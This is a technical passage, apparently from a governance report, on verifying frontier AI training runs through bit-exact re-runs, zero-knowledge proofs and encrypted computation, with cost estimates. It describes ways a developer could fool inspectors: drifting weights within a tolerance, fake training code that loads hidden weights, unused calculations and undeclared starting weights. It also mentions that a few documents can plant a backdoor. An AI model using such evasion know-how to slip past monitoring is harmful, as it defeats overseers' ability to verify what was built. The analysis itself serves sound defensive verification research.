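An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units. If it adds their partial results in whatever order they finish, the order changes from one run to the next, and the rounded total can change with it. *DASH (2026)* traces the variation in attention results to this cause. Each training step starts with the weights from the previous one, so small differences carry forward and can grow.

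Results can also differ between types of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where the same machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility across different hardware. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips. In *EigenAI* (2026), a test of running finished models, two H100 machines always gave bit-for-bit identical results, but an H100 and an older A100 never did.

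### The cost of an exact match

On identical chips, the developer can make training reproducible to the bit by choosing software that always adds numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown by training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the delay came from attention.

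The example model trained mainly on texts of 8,192 tokens, and an overhead of 8.2% would add about 2.5 million chip-hours to Meta's 30.84 million. The actual overhead at that length may be lower, because attention accounts for a smaller share of the work in a larger model. It would probably be higher in the last part of pre-training, when Meta lengthened the texts to as many as 131,072 tokens.

The measurements also leave out a common setup for large runs, in which the eight chips in a server split the arithmetic of each layer and then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's fast method for this addition is not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. Two other settings were deterministic but reduced the bandwidth between the chips by 64% and 89%. The better one could make each training step 6% to 10% longer, although the team expects much of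 the communication to overlap with calculation. They propose writing a replacement for this operation but have not yet tested it in a full training setup.

*ReplayAudit* supports the claim that exact re-runs work on models of moderate size. It repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every result matched to the last bit. Determinism made training on texts of only 512 tokens 9% to 13% slower. *DASH* reports that deterministic attention can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a schedule that makes the slowest part of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, so some developers may already accept this slowdown for their own reasons.

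Reinforcement learning is likely to add more overhead because the model also has to generate text reproducibly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), one method for doing this initially cut throughput by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%, and its developers extended it to reproducible reinforcement learning.

### Exact matches on different chips

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports training results that match exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation. Chips usually disagree only in the last digits, so rounding removes most of the differences. Rounding fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example,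 2.499 would become 2 and 2.501 would become 3. The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding decisions, and the auditor copies them in these close cases.

The method worked for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. It made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer could not predict which ones, so it had to log far more. The compressed log for GPT-2 was about 18 megabytes per step. For the example model, logging the six tables per layer mentioned earlier would take about 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) over the whole run, at 1.6 bits per number. The developer could delete each part after the random draw, but would still have to write the whole log.

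Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, do not need such a log. On every type of chip, their software adds numbers in the same order, rounds after multiplying and again after adding, and treats extremely small numbers as zero. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the random numbers stay the same however the work is divided. The order of the training data also does not depend on the number of machines.

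Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights this way and published everything needed to repeat any step on one device, whether an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. This goes well beyond the 2024 result, which did not cover training spread across many machines. But the example model is about 250 times larger than Gensyn's, and the fixed order slows the whole run, not just the steps the inspector repeats.

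A developer with secrets to protect could use the same arithmetic without publishing anything. Once someone had adapted the software, an inspector could re-run the steps on its own country's chips instead of trusting the developer's. Cankaya suggests that the developer could instead train normally but record enough settings for the facility to reproduce the order of the additions in software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes the emulator for this, which is a proof of concept for running finished models.

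### What a tolerance lets through

The alternative is to accept small differences. This adds no overhead to training, but it lets a dishonest developer alter the weights gradually. If the inspector accepts any result within a distance d of the recorded weights, the developer can shift every checkpoint by slightly less than d towards the weights it wants and still pass every check. These shifts accumulate because each check starts from a recorded checkpoint, which includes any changes the developer has already made.

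Over 30,000 intervals, these shifts could add up to almost 30,000d. Rounding errors in an honest run point in random directions and mostly cancel out, so errors of the same size would add up to only about 170d. A limit that looks tiny in one check can therefore be loose over a whole run, though these figures are only a rough guide because further training would change both totals.

Later schemes try to make the comparison more precise. *SciCheck* checks only a few training steps at a time, so differences have less time to build up. *OVIG* re-runs an interval, then calculates gradients (the direction of the next weight change) for both the recorded and the re-run weights. These gradients should be close if the two sets of weights are equivalent. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling the hardware's random variation statistically, and cite experiments in which it was small compared with the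 signs of cheating.

The rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues gives a trainer much less room to manipulate the result. A trainer that knows the auditor's type of chip can find places where the rounding could go either way and choose between the results. With 20 such places, it can choose among about a million models. But all of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer cannot produce just any model it likes.

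An exact match does not rule out cheating either, because the developer may have written code that only pretends to train the model. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that replaces the weights with a finished set hidden in the data, which would reproduce the recorded result perfectly when re-run. In the example run, the text for one of 30,000 intervals takes up about 2 gigabytes, too little to hide 810 gigabytes of weights, but the optimiser's running averages would have room for them. The inspector could require the developer to divide its code into the usual parts of a training step. The inspector could then run each part separately and replace the part that calculates the gradients with its own version.

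A developer could also declare work it never did to account for chip time spent on a hidden run. It might submit nearly the same job twice, or add calculations that don't affect the result. A re-run would match in both cases. Baker and colleagues would look for both, and regard unused calculations as the hardest to detect.

### The size of the second cluster

Suppose the inspector checks 300 randomly chosen intervals of the example run, enough for a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of them. The cost depends mainly on how often the developer saved checkpoints:

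| Checkpoints in the run | Training repeated | H100-hours | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 9.3 million | about 12,850 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 308,000 | about 430 |
| 100,000 (every step) | 0.3% | 93,000 | about 130 |

These figures assume that the second cluster works as fast per chip as Meta's did. It would have to be more than three-quarters the size of the original cluster with 1,000 checkpoints, but only about 2.6% with 30,000. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Three clusters of 430 chips would come to about 8% of the original cluster, and three of 130 to about 2.4%. Several developers could share a facility, though each would have to send its secrets outside its own buildings.

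The cluster also has a minimum size, because the weights and running averages take up about 4 terabytes. This would fill the memory of 51 H100s before counting any intermediate results. A smaller cluster could keep some of this data on drives, but would work more slowly. For an exact match, it would also have to add up its results in the same order as the original 16,384 chips. Donaghy and colleagues' software can do this on one device by working through the original machines' shares of the work one after another.

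Moving the data is easier. Each interval needs its starting checkpoint, and 300 checkpoints come to about 1.2 petabytes. Sending them over 30 days takes 3.7 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of a single fibre link. The text for 1% of the training adds less than a terabyte. If the re-run must match exactly, the developer needs to supply only a hash of each final checkpoint. If a tolerance is allowed, the facility also needs the recorded weights to measure the difference, which adds 240 terabytes.

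### Objections and pilots

The developer has to let inspector-controlled machines work on its weights, data and methods. Cankaya concedes that there is practically no acceptable level of leakage to the inspector, since even a few bits might matter. But Cankaya surveyed hidden channels and found that keeping them below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying the example model's weights would take about 205 years, but copying a page of notes on an unpublished training method would take less than a minute.

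The location of the facility is also unsettled. Putting one in every data centre would keep secrets in the building but create more places where something can go wrong. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but the developer would have to send its checkpoints there. Cankaya also lists open practical questions, such as how to install and power the equipment without giving either side a way in.

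Donaghy and colleagues object to checks that give only a probability of catching a cheat, because a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model. They want many independent auditors to repeat individual training steps until together they have covered the whole run. This works for a model whose weights and data are public. In a guarded facility, the inspector would have to repeat the entire run to get the same assurance.

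Baker and colleagues describe the existing defences against forged records as heuristic and supported by only limited experiments. They list small, jointly secured clusters among the things that still need to be built.

Two companies have begun testing parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says its pilot combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. DiFR checks the output of finished models despite small numerical differences, so the pilot tests re-running inference rather than training. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping. Cankaya describes its first memory-wiping experiments as early-stage.

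The startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with monitoring equipment so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the equipment. That team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The article gives no results from either project.

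## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running samples requires machines that both sides will allow to handle the developer's secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer keeps its weights and data on its own machines and sends the inspector a proof file that an ordinary computer can check. But for language models with billions of weights, generating the proof for one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

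### Turning a training step into equations

The developer first writes the training step as a long list of equations. Every number the step produces becomes an unknown, and each equation connects a few of them. For example, an output equals the sum of certain products, or a new weight equals the old weight minus a correction. The developer then commits to a value for every unknown and proves, without revealing the values, that they satisfy all the equations.

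The proof uses exact arithmetic in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. Results wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock. To represent the model's weights in this field, the developer multiplies each one by an agreed scale and drops the remaining decimals. At a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.0374 becomes 37, and a weight of −0.025 becomes p − 25. These fixed-point numbers differ slightly from the floating-point numbers that AI chips use in training.

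Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The sumcheck protocol lets an inspector check a product without repeating the multiplication. Here is an example with p = 1,009 and two small matrices scaled by 10 (a semicolon separates the rows):

| Matrix | Real values | Values in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2; 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 2; 3, 4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6; 0.7, 0.8 | 5, 6; 7, 8 |
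| A × B | 0.19, 0.22; 0.43, 0.50 | 19, 22; 43, 50 |

1. The developer commits to all three matrices.
2. The inspector picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. The developer uses the 3 to combine the rows of A, taking −2 times the first row plus 3 times the second, which gives (7, 8). It uses the 5 to combine the columns of B, taking −4 times the first plus 5 times the second, which gives (10, 12). Combining the rows and columns of the product in the same way gives 166. If the product is right, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must also be 166, so this one sum tests all four entries.
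3. The developer sends the polynomial g(x) = (7 + x)(10 + 2x) = 70 + 24x + 2x². Its value at 0 is the first term of the sum, 70, and its value at 1 is the second, 96. The inspector checks that they add up to 166.
4. The inspector picks another random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 198. The developer proves from its commitments that the two factors are 11 and 18 at that point. Their product is 198, so the inspector accepts.

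Suppose the developer had written 20 instead of 19 in the product. The combined value would be 174, and the developer would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 174, such as 70 + 32x + 2x². At 4, this polynomial equals 230, but the value computed from the committed matrices is still 198. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so a random choice among 1,009 numbers almost always exposes the error. Real systems choose among about 2^255 numbers.

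Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 terms (a typical length in the example model) takes 14 rounds. The last step needs a commitment that lets the developer prove a weighted sum of the committed numbers without opening any of them. The developer adds random masks to the polynomials, which would otherwise reveal information about the matrices. The developer can also replace the inspector's random choices with hashes of everything sent so far, so that the proof requires no back-and-forth with the inspector.

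Some functions in a model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the two sides publish a table of every allowed input and its output, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table. One method turns each pair into a single number. If the table contains 2, 5 and 9, and the developer used 5 twice and 9 once, then for a random number β:

1/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 9) = 2/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 9)

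The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by how often the developer used that entry. A value outside the table, such as 6, would add a term to the left that nothing on the right could match, so the two sides would differ for almost every β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck works here too.

A training step needs more of these checks than a prediction does. For every matrix product in the prediction, training adds two more, one to compute the correction to the weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Updating the weights then adds divisions and square roots.

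Recursion combines the proofs of many steps into one. Checking a proof is a short computation, so the developer can include in the proof for step 2 a proof that step 1's proof passed its check. The proof for step 2 then covers both steps, and if the developer repeats this at each step, the last proof covers the whole run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a fine-tuning system called VFT that combines its proofs into one certificate. VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four AI chips, and checking takes less than 0.2 seconds. Recursion saves the inspector work, but the developer still has to prove every step.

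### Systems that have proved real training

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), by Garg, Goel and colleagues, introduced the first practical proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) extended the idea to neural networks, added a special method for a common activation function and its backward pass, and used a graphics chip to generate the proofs. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves full training steps of an image classifier. In ZkAudit, published the same year by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer commits to the data and proves the training, then proves that the answers to an auditor's questions are correct.

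VeriLoRA (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs of training to language models by proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full training. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of the add-on, and runs on one A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The figures below for Garg and colleagues, Kaizen and ZkAudit come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and those for VeriLoRA come from Xia and colleagues. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

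| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | Time to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | about 1,000 | 600 s | 3,690 s |
| zkDL | 8-layer network | 10 million | under 1 s per step | not listed |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 218 s |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | included |
| VeriLoRA | Language models with LoRA | 3 to 13 billion, mostly frozen | 122–249 s per step | 156–554 s |

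The number of weights accounts for little of the difference in speed between zkDL and Kaizen. VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so each weight is used in far more arithmetic. At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, and the example model has 40,000 times as many weights as VGG-11. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that their re-running method is about 220 times as efficient per step, but their auditor has to see the training data.

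VeriLoRA is closer to practical use. Proving a thousand fine-tuning steps at 249 seconds each would take about three days, which a developer might accept for an important model. But if proving the example's whole pre-training run took a thousand times as much computation as the run itself, it would require about 31 billion chip-hours, or about 215 years on Meta's 16,384 chips.

Xia and colleagues (Wang is also an author of VeriLoRA) measured which parts of the proof take the most time. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits, so the chip has to split each multiplication into many smaller ones. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one step of a 7-billion-weight model, VeriLoRA allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on one chip only because the program handled one layer at a time. Proofs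 about the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds whatever the length of the text, while proofs about the intermediate values rose from 6 seconds for 64 tokens to 55 seconds for 2,048. Checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as making it.

### Proving the result instead of the run

zkLLMPoT, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026, leaves training out of the proof to avoid the computation needed to prove each step. The auditor first chooses a measure, usually the model's loss (how badly it predicts a text). The auditor picks the test texts only after the developer has committed to the finished weights, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then runs the committed model on the texts and proves the resulting loss.

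Proving time no longer depends on the length of training. Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a single A100 and a text of 512 tokens. Checking takes less than half a second. However, these times are sums of separate measurements. The team timed operations such as matrix products and softmax on synthetic numbers, and estimated some times by interpolation. They do not report the time for a complete proof on a real model.

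Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to the example model's weights would take 14 to 16 hours on one such chip, and the developer would have to do this only once per model.

This kind of proof can support a claim such as "this model performs no better than X on these chemistry questions", if the developer has not trained the model to hide its ability. It cannot support a claim about the size of the run, because many training histories can produce the same loss. The developer could have used ten times the declared computation, started from an undeclared model or trained on forbidden data. A surprisingly low loss might make an inspector suspicious, but the developer could attribute it to better data or methods. The proof also covers a fixed-point copy of the weights, so someone has to show that the copy behaves like the model in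 use.

The auditor also has to know the model's architecture. Balan and colleagues describe a similar problem for proofs of training, where the public checking procedure reveals how the developer trained the model. For many developers, the training method is one of the secrets the inspection was supposed to protect.

### The dispute over frontier scale

Baker and colleagues doubt that zero-knowledge proofs suit large training runs, because the proofs require enormous computation and do not keep the architecture confidential. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that a proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies cryptographic proofs of training as still requiring research and development.

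In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that the obstacle is how people have built these proofs. Earlier systems prove all the arithmetic in a training step, using a fixed-point copy of the model. The new design proves randomly chosen parts of the floating-point work the chips actually did. The team estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029.

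Balan and colleagues mention two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that already used sampling, producing proofs only for randomly selected parts of the training. Floating-point numbers are the harder problem. Sumcheck relies on regrouping sums, as in the example that combined rows and columns, but regrouping floating-point sums changes the rounding, so an honest result would fail the check.

The new design therefore checks individual outputs. For each one, the developer supplies the row and column that produced it and proves that they match the record the developer committed to during training. The proof repeats the sum in the order the chip used. It splits every number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses about 90 equations to check each multiplication and addition, including the rounding. A table of all 65,536 possible inputs is enough to check functions on 16-bit numbers.

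These checks run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that it ran a program correctly. The program is public, but the description of the model is a private input, so the same program works for any supported model. The inspector would learn the number of layers and could infer the model's approximate size, but would not learn the rest of its architecture. This would answer one of Baker and colleagues' objections.

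The developer would make a first proof before the main run, by performing one training step on data that the inspector picks at random from the committed set. During the run, the inspector would ask for proofs of other steps. Each would carry a running total of computation:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The proof fails if the total exceeds the declared limit. In a run of 100,000 steps like the example, each step would add about 3.8 × 10^20 operations, for a total of 3.8 × 10^25.

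### How far the estimates hold

The 2% to 10% figure covers only the developer's extra work during training, mainly bit-exact determinism and hashing. Proofs are a separate expense, for which the team budgets about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million run. This pays for a mixture of checks, most of them on a single operation or layer.

That mixture contains only ten full-step proofs, at about $14,000 each. A "step" in these estimates is also much smaller than a real training step, covering only 2,048 tokens. At Meta's reported speed, one H100 could train on that many tokens in about 12 seconds. Proving the step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, or roughly two million times as much chip time.

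The proposal saves money by requiring very few proofs, not by making each proof cheaper than Baker and colleagues estimated. The example run contains about 7.6 billion pieces of this size, and the inspector would ask for full proofs of ten. If the run had 100,000 steps, each step would contain about 76,000 pieces on average. Proving every piece in one step separately would cost around $1 billion, so the inspector would have to sample within steps too. Larger pieces might be more economical because the number of samples per table would stay the same, but some of the sums would get longer.

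Sampling within a piece also appears to reduce the number of equations by less than the paper reports. The paper gives 5.5 × 10^18 equations for checking every multiplication, but 405 billion weights, 2,048 tokens, three matrix products and 90 equations per operation multiply to about 2.2 × 10^17. The sampled check uses 2.6 × 10^13 equations, so the reduction is a factor of about 8,600, not the reported 82,000. This does not change the estimate for the sampled check itself, although the paper says its assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

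Using few proofs also weakens the guarantee. If 1% of the pieces were false throughout, ten full proofs would find one only about 10% of the time. How much the smaller checks would help depends on how many operations the developer falsified in each piece. The paper's security calculation assumes 1,000 fully checked steps, which would cost $14 million and keep 1,024 chips busy for about 290 days. For attention, the design takes 500 samples per table instead of 4,605, so it would miss a table with 1% false entries about 0.7% of the time.

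The team estimates that checking a claim about the size of a run would cost much less, between $15,000 and $25,000. If the developer trained a wider model than it declared, the committed weights would have the wrong shape, and one opening could reveal this. An undeclared extra layer would make the corrections passed back through the model inconsistent with its description. The section on committing to a record describes the checks for extra data and extra steps.

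But the running total begins at the weights the developer committed to before the run. If these weights came from an earlier, undeclared run, the total would be correct for the declared run but far too low for the model. A proof that the starting weights were freshly generated random numbers would rule this out, but the team leaves that to a later version. The design also does not yet cover sparse models, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres.

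The biggest uncertainty is whether backpropagation, the calculation that finds the correction for each weight, works at all in this kind of proof. The team calls this the riskiest of its 13 open problems, and at one point writes that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a million or more weights. Read literally, this is wrong, because Kaizen had done it for a network with 10 million weights two years earlier, and ZkAudit for one with 3.5 million.

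The fuller description of the problem asks more narrowly for a proof for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, with corrections that match the chips' results to the last bit. Kaizen used an image classifier and fixed-point numbers, and VeriLoRA proved only the training of small add-ons, also with numbers converted from floating point. These systems show that the mathematics of backpropagation fits into a zero-knowledge proof, so a fundamental obstacle seems unlikely. They provide much less evidence about the cost of checking floating-point rounding. The team writes that a negative result would force it to redesign the protocol.

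If developers trained with 8-bit integers and added the results as 32-bit integers, regrouping the additions would no longer change the sum, and checks that need much less computation would work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that no frontier model is trained entirely this way. Researchers are also working on a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors, but it would need a limit that separates rounding from cheating, and a loose limit let forgers defeat proof-of-learning.

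### What the cryptography assumes

All these proofs assume that certain calculations are too hard for the developer. VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT use commitments based on elliptic curves, which are binding only if the developer can't solve the discrete logarithm problem. This problem is to find how many times one point on the curve must be added to itself to produce another given point. A developer that could solve it could open one commitment to two different sets of weights, and so prove false claims.

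A solution to the discrete logarithm problem would let a developer forge zkLLMPoT's proofs, but it would not expose the secrets in the commitments. The developer adds a random value to each commitment, which makes it equally compatible with every possible set of weights, however much computing power the inspector has. A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, so these proofs do not offer long-term protection against forgery.

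Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely mainly on hash functions, which Xia and colleagues consider plausibly safe against quantum computers. The network tap would use SHA-256, a long-established standard. The developer's tables would use Poseidon, a newer function that needs about one-hundredth as many equations inside a proof as SHA-256. In this design, both secrecy and binding depend on the hash functions. The design also allows an optional outer proof called Groth16, which reintroduces elliptic curves and requires a one-time setup. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

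A large quantum computer or an advance in mathematics could break the elliptic curves, so it seems safer to base new inspection systems on established hash functions and to make the commitment scheme replaceable. Xia and colleagues compared the two kinds of commitment on a single transformer block. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large but took a third less time to make, although the two versions also used different finite fields. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based system that could prove a large language model end to end.

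## Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the developer's secrets. An inspector with a secret test, such as Harack's questions about biological weapons, would have to show the developer the questions before the developer could prove how its model answers them. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE) let both sides keep their inputs secret in the same computation.

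### Arithmetic on split numbers

MPC splits every secret number into random-looking shares, as in the earlier example of a firm's three branches. Suppose that only the last two digits of any result count. The developer's model contains the weight 7, and the inspector's test contains the number 12:

| Secret number | Developer's share | Inspector's share | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
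| Weight | 52 | 55 | 07 |
| Test value | 81 | 31 | 12 |

To add the secrets, each machine adds its own shares. The developer's machine gets 52 + 81 = 133, which is 33 modulo 100, and the inspector's gets 55 + 31 = 86. The sum of these results is 119, which is 19 modulo 100 and equals 7 + 12. The machines don't have to exchange anything until they reveal the result.

Multiplication is harder, because the product contains terms such as 52 × 31 whose factors are on different machines. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product. The machines receive shares of all three in advance. For example, the triple could be 5, 9 and 45, with shares of 60 and 45 for the first number, 30 and 79 for the second, and 20 and 25 for the product.

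1. Each machine subtracts its share of 5 from its share of the weight, and its share of 9 from its share of the test value. The machines exchange the results and learn that the differences are 2 and 3. These reveal nothing about 7 and 12, because neither side knows the 5 or the 9.
2. The product is (5 + 2) × (9 + 3) = 45 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 5 + 6. The developer's machine calculates 20 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 60 + 6 = 266, or 66. The inspector's calculates 25 + 2 × 79 + 3 × 45 = 318, or 18.
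3. The new shares add up to 84, which is 7 × 12.

Each machine had to send two numbers for one multiplication, and the next multiplication needs a fresh triple. Independent multiplications can share a message, but each layer of a model needs the previous layer's results, so the machines keep waiting for each other. Comparisons take more messages than multiplications. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) estimated that running BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, on one text of 128 tokens would take 8.2 seconds over a local network and 232 seconds over a slow long-distance connection, with the triples already prepared.

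A newer variant, function secret sharing, reduces the number of messages but needs large one-time keys. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two parties ran BERT-large, a larger model, on a text of the same length in 3 seconds. They exchanged 2.4 gigabytes and used up 37 gigabytes of keys. Whoever generates the keys or triples could help one side read the other's secrets, so both sides have to trust that party or generate the keys or triples together.

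### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs far less communication than multiparty computation, but every operation adds to the noise that hides the numbers. A toy scheme, much too weak for real use, shows how the noise works. The secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, the inspector adds a multiple of 10 as noise, then a random multiple of 1,009. To decrypt, the inspector divides by 1,009 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

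- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + 57 × 1,009 = 57,536.
- 4 becomes 4 + 10 + 88 × 1,009 = 88,806.

The developer can add and multiply these ciphertexts without the key. Their sum has a remainder of 23 + 14 = 37, which decrypts to its last digit, 7, as it should. Their product has a remainder of 23 × 14 = 322, which decrypts to 2, the last digit of 12. But if the developer squares that product, the remainder should be 103,684, which is larger than the key. Decryption instead finds a remainder of 766 and returns 6, when the correct answer is 4.

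CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language models, packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted block and allows only a limited number of successive multiplications. Once these run out, "bootstrapping" refreshes the block by carrying out a form of decryption while the numbers stay encrypted. *Cachemir* (2026) uses settings that allow 13 successive multiplications between refreshes, and the refresh itself uses another 15. CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so developers have to replace functions such as exponentials with polynomials.

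*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one refresh takes about 19 milliseconds on an H100, but a model needs a great many of them. Other operations can take longer than refreshing. In *MOAI* (2026), running Llama-3-8B on a single token took about 24 seconds per layer, including about 18 seconds to multiply by the model's weights.

Network speed hardly matters for homomorphic encryption. Huang et al. estimated that it would take 149 seconds for BERT-Base on any connection, which was slower than multiparty computation on a local network but faster than the 232 seconds for multiparty computation on a slow one. You et al. have since reported 15 seconds for homomorphic encryption on an H100, a faster chip than the one in that comparison.

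### A secret test on a secret model

With MPC, the developer would supply shares of its weights, and the inspector would supply shares of its questions and answer key. The machines would reveal only the score. With HE, the inspector would encrypt the questions and answer key and send them to the developer, which would run its model on the encrypted questions and return an encrypted score. If the developer returned the model's answers instead, the inspector would learn much more about the model. The same methods can compare an inspector's list of forbidden documents with the training data (see the section on data claims).

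Neither method shows that the developer used its real model. The developer could submit a weaker model without knowledge of weapons, unless the input is tied to an earlier commitment. With HE, it could also skip the test and return an encrypted zero. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cerium* that HE keeps data confidential but does not by itself guarantee a correct result.

Most published speeds apply only when the parties are assumed to be "honest but curious", meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. Rival states can't assume this of each other. Stronger MPC protocols detect parties that deviate, but they require more computation and traffic. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) did not test this protection for training a BERT model over a long-distance network, because they considered such training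 beyond the state of the art.

MPC also fails if the parties pool their shares. Huang and colleagues therefore doubt that it is realistic to put all the machines in one place, where a single company may control them. Sharing a building seems better suited to an inspection, because the developer and inspector are opponents and could each guard their own machine while getting the speed of a local network. But in MPC both sides run the same program, so the inspector would learn the model's architecture. With HE only the developer runs the model, although the inspector could still get hints about the architecture from the running time.

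### The largest models so far

Lycklama and colleagues report what appears to be the largest training run under MPC. Three parties fine-tuned a BERT model with 85 million weights on 2,500 short texts. One pass through the texts would take 5.4 days on a local network. The team partly extrapolated this figure, which assumes that all parties follow the protocol.

Training under HE has been even smaller in scale. *ReBoot* (2025) trained simple networks entirely on encrypted images and tables. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a two-layer language model whose layers have about 14 million weights, most of them frozen and unencrypted. One batch of 16 texts took 650 seconds on an H200 chip, with 63% of that time spent refreshing ciphertexts.

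Both methods have run already trained models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-2-7B between two parties at about 22 seconds per generated token. They report almost the same time over a long-distance connection of 305 megabits a second, but that time probably leaves out most of the traffic. The connection can carry about 0.85 gigabytes in 22 seconds, while *FuseFSS* measured 2.8 gigabytes of traffic for the same underlying protocol on the much smaller BERT-large.

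A homomorphic encryption implementation by You and colleagues took 94.5 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B on one H100, or 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 chips. An open-source implementation by Fan, Chen and colleagues took 366 seconds on one H100 (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, 2026). Memory is also a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculated that Llama-3-8B would need 112 terabytes in encoded form, then found a way to compress this about a hundredfold.

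These HE times are for processing a prompt. Generating text is much slower if the inspector stays offline, because the developer's machine has to choose each token without being able to decrypt it. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 544 seconds and 1,072 refreshes per token for GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights.

Scaling these results by the amount of arithmetic gives rough figures for the example model:

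| Work | Largest model so far | Estimate for the example model | Slowdown against ordinary computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, MPC | 85 million weights | 630,000 years on 16,384 machines | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Training, HE | 14 million weights | 270,000 years on 16,384 chips | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Running, MPC | 7 billion weights | 21 minutes per token | 3 to 4 orders of magnitude |
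| Running, HE | 8 billion weights | 80 minutes to read 128 tokens on one chip | about 4 orders of magnitude |

The training estimates assume the work divides perfectly among the machines. The MPC machines had no AI chips, so better hardware would narrow that gap, but neither MPC nor homomorphic encryption is close to usable for pre-training. Running the finished model looks possible if the test is short.

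### Using MPC only for the audit

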